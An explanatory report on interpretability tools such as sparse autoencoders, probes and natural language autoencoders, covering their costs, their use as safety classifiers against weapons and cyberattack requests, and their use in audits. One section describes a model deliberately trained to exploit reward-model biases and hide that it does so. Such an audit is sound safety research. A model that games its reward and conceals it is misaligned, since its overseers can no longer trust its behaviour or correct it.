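| Situation | Fixed cost | Saving per concept | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated texts, latents not checked | $1,150 | $0.011 | 105,000 |
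| Expert labels, latents not checked | $1,150 | $144 | 8 |
| Expert labels, 48 texts to check each latent | $1,150 | $96 | 12 |
| Expert labels, all 144 texts to check each latent | $1,150 | $0 | never |
| Expert labels, latents not checked, five successive models | $5,750 | $144 | 40 |
| Expert labels, latents not checked, public dictionary | $0 | $144 | 1 |

If a language model generates the example texts, 80% of the dictionary's latents would have to match concepts someone wants for the dictionary to break even. If the concepts share negative examples, the break-even point rises above 200,000 concepts, which is more than the number of latents. A dictionary is therefore hard to justify on cost alone when a language model can write suitable examples.

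If experts do the labeling, the break-even point falls to about ten concepts, but only if choosing a latent takes fewer labels than finding a direction. The calculation also assumes that both methods work equally well, but the AxBench results suggest that choosing latents by description alone, which saves the money spent on labels, usually gives a worse detector.

When the language model is retrained, directions are cheaper to update than dictionaries. The researcher can run the new model on the same labelled texts for a fraction of a cent per concept, whereas training a new dictionary costs $1,150. Fine-tuning an old dictionary is cheaper than training a new one. McDougall and colleagues sped up training of the autoencoders for the chat models by starting from those for the base models. If each update costs a tenth as much as a new dictionary, covering five models costs 1.4 times as much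 as covering one, and the break-even point is 12 concepts instead of 40.

The same arithmetic helps explain why a company might release a dictionary publicly. At the efficiency and price assumed here, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute costs about $540,000, as much as expert labels for about 3,800 concepts. One project is unlikely to recover that, but many research groups can share the dictionary. They may also want it for finding concepts that nobody has named, which this calculation leaves out.

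### Running costs per token

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B multiplies 3,584 pairs of numbers and adds the results, which takes about 7,000 operations. Computing all the latents takes one such dot product for each.

| Detector | Operations per token | Share of the model's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, difference-in-means or one JumpReLU latent | 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| Probe on 128 JumpReLU latents | 0.9 million | 0.005% |
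| All 16,384 latents | 117 million | 0.7% |
| All 131,072 latents | 940 million | 5% |
| All 262,144 latents | 1.9 billion | 10% |
| All 1,048,576 latents | 7.5 billion | 42% |

Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design. Wu and colleagues point out that a single JumpReLU latent can be computed alone, because its value doesn't depend on the others. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the most active latents, so the program has to compute all of them to know which ones to keep. The compute needed for a full dictionary therefore matters mainly for TopK designs and for exploration. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents for most users.

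Attention pooling still takes little compute on long texts. Kramár and colleagues show that a program can compute it by updating two running totals, one of the weights and one of the weighted scores, without going back over earlier tokens.

These figures apply only if the model is already processing the text, an assumption McKenzie and colleagues state for their probes. If another model wrote the text, someone has to run the probed model just to get its activations, which takes 18 billion operations per token for Gemma 2 9B. The probe then saves no compute compared with a language-model classifier of the same size.

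Steering with a fixed vector takes about as little compute as probing. A 50-token prompt adds roughly 5% to the cost of a 1,000-token conversation unless the provider caches it. However, prompting steered much better than a fixed vector on AxBench.

### Probes as first-stage classifiers at Anthropic

A probe uses so little compute that AI companies can run one on every request and send only suspicious requests to a classifier that uses more. If that classifier uses $C$ units of compute per request and a fraction $f$ of requests reach it, the average compute per request is about $fC$.

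Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on requests about biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Their best linear probes did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Using a good probe as the first stage cut the full system's compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The exact saving is uncertain because Anthropic did not disclose the models' sizes and gave only illustrative compute figures for the probes.

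In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations as the model answers. If the score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and the system combines both scores. The table compares this design with earlier ones. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

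| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three, and the remaining factor of about 14 comes mostly from the probe, which escalated only 5.5% of traffic. The comparison with the two language models is a cleaner test of the probe design, which uses eight times less compute than they do.

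Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the company's first such system. The traffic figures come from a month of shadow deployment, which normally means that the system scores real conversations without acting on them. The evidence that the system is also more secure is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the rate for the two language models.

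### Probes at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language-model classifiers for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini, but the figures below come from test sets, not production. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows, and uses the highest average.

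| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Linear probe, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
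| Weighted total | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The selected probe's overall score was close to Flash's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But most of the weight in that score is on false alarms, so it partly hides how often the probe missed attacks over several turns or in stories. The plain linear probe cost just as little but missed almost every attack in a long prompt, so the simplest baseline would not have been good enough here.

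Sending uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The size of this gain is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers plotted the trade-off using the test data. They also give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

### The hidden costs of probes

Good training data can cost far more than computing the probe. Kramár and colleagues trained on only 3,175 examples, but cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a past breach worked. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, which language models wrote from a set of rules. Expert labels at $1 each would have cost $70,000, about 60 times as much as the dictionary in the break-even calculation. A probe on latents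 would also need such labels.

Long texts also make the engineering harder. At 3,584 numbers per token and four bytes per number, the activations for a single million-token prompt take up 14 gigabytes. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the training data, training required 22 times as many resources. They avoided this by training their selected probe only on short prompts. Their work to find a good design included 100 training runs per design, each with different random starting values, and an automated search through about 2,500 programs.

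If a company changes its rules about which requests are harmful, it has to relabel the affected examples and retrain the probe. With a prompted language model, it can start by editing the prompt. The probe may also need new examples to cover new kinds of attack.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, while a separate text classifier can guard several models. Collecting new activations and retraining the probe for another model takes little compute, but someone must also choose new thresholds and test the system again. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

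## Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

A researcher has to choose a concept, such as baseball, before computing a difference-in-means direction or training a linear probe for it. These methods therefore don't help someone who wants to find out what a dataset contains, or why a model has started to behave oddly. A sparse autoencoder gives them a long list of candidate concepts to look through. Some of the best results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks like these, although simpler methods have since done well on several of them.

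Difference-in-means can still help when there are two groups of texts to compare. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gives a direction, and the researcher can work out what it represents by reading the passages in a large corpus that score highest on it. But this direction mixes every difference between the groups. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher ranks the latents by how much their average values differ between the groups and reads the descriptions of the top ones, so each difference can appear separately.

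### Flaws in labelled datasets

Using autoencoder latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that question marks distinguished the harmless requests from the harmful ones in their harmful-intent data. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and the latents also revealed other formatting differences between these public collections, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone. They also point out that the autoencoder can belong to a different model from the one under study, since the flaw is in the data.

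Kantamneni and colleagues also found, through a latent, the extra full stops at the end of AI-written texts. The latent separated AI from human texts with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and its highest scores were also on punctuation. They already knew what to look for, so this doesn't show how soon someone who started with the probe would have noticed the flaw. Counting question marks and final characters would have exposed the flaws in both datasets without any model.

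Descriptions of latents can also be misleading. One latent detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

Kantamneni and colleagues' grammar data had a different flaw, wrong labels. One latent that was active on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 on the original labels. But many of the sentences it flagged that were labelled "grammatical" were ungrammatical. Logistic regression also found such sentences, and most of those that both methods flagged were ungrammatical. When the dataset's creators had native speakers check the data, the speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, about half the rate the language-model judges found, so some of the apparent errors may be the judges' own.

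The latent's better score on the mislabelled sentences means that it finds more of them, but that doesn't by itself make it a better tool for the job, because it also flags more sentences to check. With either method, about half of the flagged sentences are real errors, because both methods agreed with the judges about as often as the original labels did. For example, suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a detector is right about 750 sentences. If it catches 150 of the wrong labels, it must also be wrong about 150 of the correctly labelled sentences, so half of the 300 sentences it flags are real errors.

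### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders suit unknown concepts better than known ones. Simple baselines usually outperform them at detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the concept is the output. A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the research question. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but it would count as unknown if nobody knew that it makes people click on headlines.

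They also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Suppose a baseball latent misses a third of all baseball headlines. Used as a detector, it gets that third wrong. But a researcher can still use it to form the hypothesis that baseball attracts readers, then label the headlines for baseball and test the hypothesis without the latent.

One of their two main examples is a study by Lindsey and others at Anthropic, which used a method closely related to sparse autoencoders to examine how a model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

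Peng and colleagues consider two objections to their distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Acting on known concepts may be the more important problem, and the distinction may be too sharp, since some later studies got better results from sparse autoencoder latents on known concepts. The distinction also doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are better at discovery than other methods. Showing that requires comparing them with baselines, as it does for detection.

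### Generating hypotheses about text

The other main example does have baselines. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for concepts that predict a number or label attached to each text, such as how many people clicked on a headline. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, and train a small sparse autoencoder on these vectors.
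2. Predict the target from the latents, using a regression with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only 20 of them.
3. Have a language model describe each remaining latent. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

To test the hypotheses, the researchers had another language model label new texts for each described concept, then used a regression to find which concepts predicted the target. They compared their method with three others. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the target and describes its units. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples. The table shows how many of 20 hypotheses were statistically significant on each dataset, and the cost and running time for the speeches.

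| Method | Headlines: clicks | Restaurant reviews: rating | US Congress speeches: party | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 | 18 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 | 905 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 | 3 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 | 575 |

The sparse autoencoder produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with at most 24 for any other method. It needs little compute here because it has only about a thousand latents and takes precomputed embeddings as input. To limit costs, NLParam and HypoGeniC trained on at most 20,000 texts per dataset, while the sparse autoencoder used all 114,000 speeches. But its lead was largest on the headlines, where every method trained on the full training set.

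The count is higher for more varied hypotheses, and the gap is smaller by other measures. HypoGeniC's hypotheses explained slightly more of the variation in restaurant ratings (78% against 76%), although its best ones, such as disappointment with the meal, nearly restated the rating. Peng and colleagues report that selecting coordinates of the raw embeddings instead of latents also gave worse hypotheses. A difference-in-means direction between popular and unpopular headlines would have been another simple baseline, but it would have produced one blended hypothesis instead of 20.

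Movva and colleagues also proved a bound on how much predictive power a latent can lose when a description replaces it. Let $S$ be the gap in the average target between texts with and without a concept, for a target between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be the smaller of two shares: how often the latent is active when the described concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the latent is active. Then

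$$\left|S_{\text{description}} - S_{\text{latent}}\right| \le \frac{1-q}{\min(P_{\text{no concept}},\ P_{\text{latent inactive}})}$$

Suppose the latent and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines and the latent's gap is 0.15. If $q$ is 0.8, the bound is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which is larger than the gap, so the described concept might have no effect. Only a $q$ above about 0.87 rules this out. The significant headline hypotheses had gaps between 0.08 and 0.26, so the test on new texts is essential.

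### Comparing datasets and versions of a model

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to describe how the outputs of two models differ. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 65,000 latents were active anywhere in each text. To compare two datasets, they calculated the share of texts in each dataset on which each latent was active, then took the difference. They then improved the descriptions of the 200 latents with the largest differences and had a language model summarise them.

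Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder's latents to find differences between models, such as that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. The baselines, language models that read pairs of answers and proposed differences, used two to eight times as many tokens and found smaller differences on average. This token count excludes training the autoencoder, which already existed. Jiang and colleagues also planted odd correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in 10 of 1,000 texts. The latents revealed these correlations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only for some orderings.

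This approach works even on models whose activations are secret, because it needs only their outputs. If the activations of both versions are available, a simpler comparison needs no dictionary or concept labels. Run the old and new versions on the same $n$ texts and average the differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{new}} - h_i^{\text{old}}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is a difference-in-means direction whose label is the model version. Most of what the texts contribute cancels, as with matched pairs. The subtraction makes sense only if the new version comes from further training of the old one, since two models trained separately don't share coordinates. To interpret $\Delta$, a researcher can check which output tokens it makes more likely, or add it to the old model's activations and read what the model writes.

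The average difference $\Delta$ reveals changes that affect most texts, such as a new tone of voice, but is bad at revealing rare ones. If a secret trigger phrase shifts the activations by a vector $v$ in one text in 1,000, it adds only $v/1000$ to $\Delta$. Two changes that always occur together also appear in $\Delta$ only as their sum. A sparse autoencoder may separate them if it has suitable latents.

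### Describing activations in words

Newer tools dispense with a fixed list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the second, $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

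$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

The goal is to reconstruct the activation, as in a sparse autoencoder, but from a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. At that stage the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

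The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first plausible cue in the prompt, the word "vodka", and replacing that word with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answers. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and the researchers then found such examples.

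The descriptions also contain many false statements, including quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

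An audit is a harder test of discovery, because the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

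In an earlier audit of such a model, semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was competitive with sparse autoencoders. Marks thinks this mainly shows that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than expected. In later work by Bricken and others, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way to search the documents.

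Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder without the invented documents. An automated auditor could question the model and use various combinations of these tools and training-data search. The auditor succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any combination. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

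With the natural language autoencoder, auditors could succeed even without the training data. The tool also helped when they could search all of the data. But when they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, search alone did well and the autoencoder added nothing. Auditors with this smaller collection did better than those with all the data, who mostly searched the data from later training.

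The natural language autoencoder had an advantage over the sparse autoencoder because both of its halves started as copies of the audited model, so they already had some knowledge of the invented study. The result also depended on the layer, since a version trained on a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the objective can't train a linear probe for it. The average activation difference between this model and an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have been a fair, simple baseline, but the test didn't include it.

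### Tests against a reader of the text

A description of an activation is useful only if it adds information that readers can't get from the text itself. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that arose without special training. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

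Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict from the transcript whether such an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, and two other predictors gave similar results. The tools' outputs usually included both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. When the edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output contained such a link in only 0.6% of cases.

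The activations from one prompt may contain little information about what would happen with another. Anyone with access to the model can also make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because a predictor that could intervene could come close to running the experiment, so their result doesn't count against directions used for steering.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where the descriptions did help. They had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. It guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text for almost all of 32 ways of asking. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so using a stronger model is a simpler way to learn about the writer. The descriptions are more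 useful for learning what Qwen represents.

Longer training didn't always improve scores. Scores for identifying a book's period and naming the method behind a maths answer fell after the first 100 training steps, although the reconstructions kept improving. The score for bloggers' ages stopped rising, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about age. Training a linear probe on the age labels would test this with little compute. If the probe did well on new blogs, the activations must contain the information, and it must be missing from the descriptions.

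### Removing a known bias without data that isolate it

Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unexpected problems, and sees more value in cases where people know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, and every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man. The difference in means between the two classes contains both profession and gender, and relabelling these biographies cannot separate them.

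With a sparse autoencoder, a person can read descriptions of the latents that influence the classifier and switch off those related to gender. Marks and others did this on a dataset of biographies without gender labels, using a method called SHIFT. Marks thinks hardly any other technique could work under these conditions.

A much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, later did well on the same task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one, but thinks the argument for SHIFT still holds. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

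For gender, that doubt seems justified. A language model can write pairs of sentences that differ only in "she" and "he", and a researcher can use them to compute a gender direction and erase it from the biographies' activations. This breaks Marks's rule against using data that isolates the concept, but it costs about a cent. The method is harder to apply to another of Marks's examples, in which a model's answers might reflect either its own beliefs or its prediction of what a person believes. To tell which, the researcher needs examples where the person is wrong and the researcher knows it, and nobody may be able to supply these for the hardest questions.
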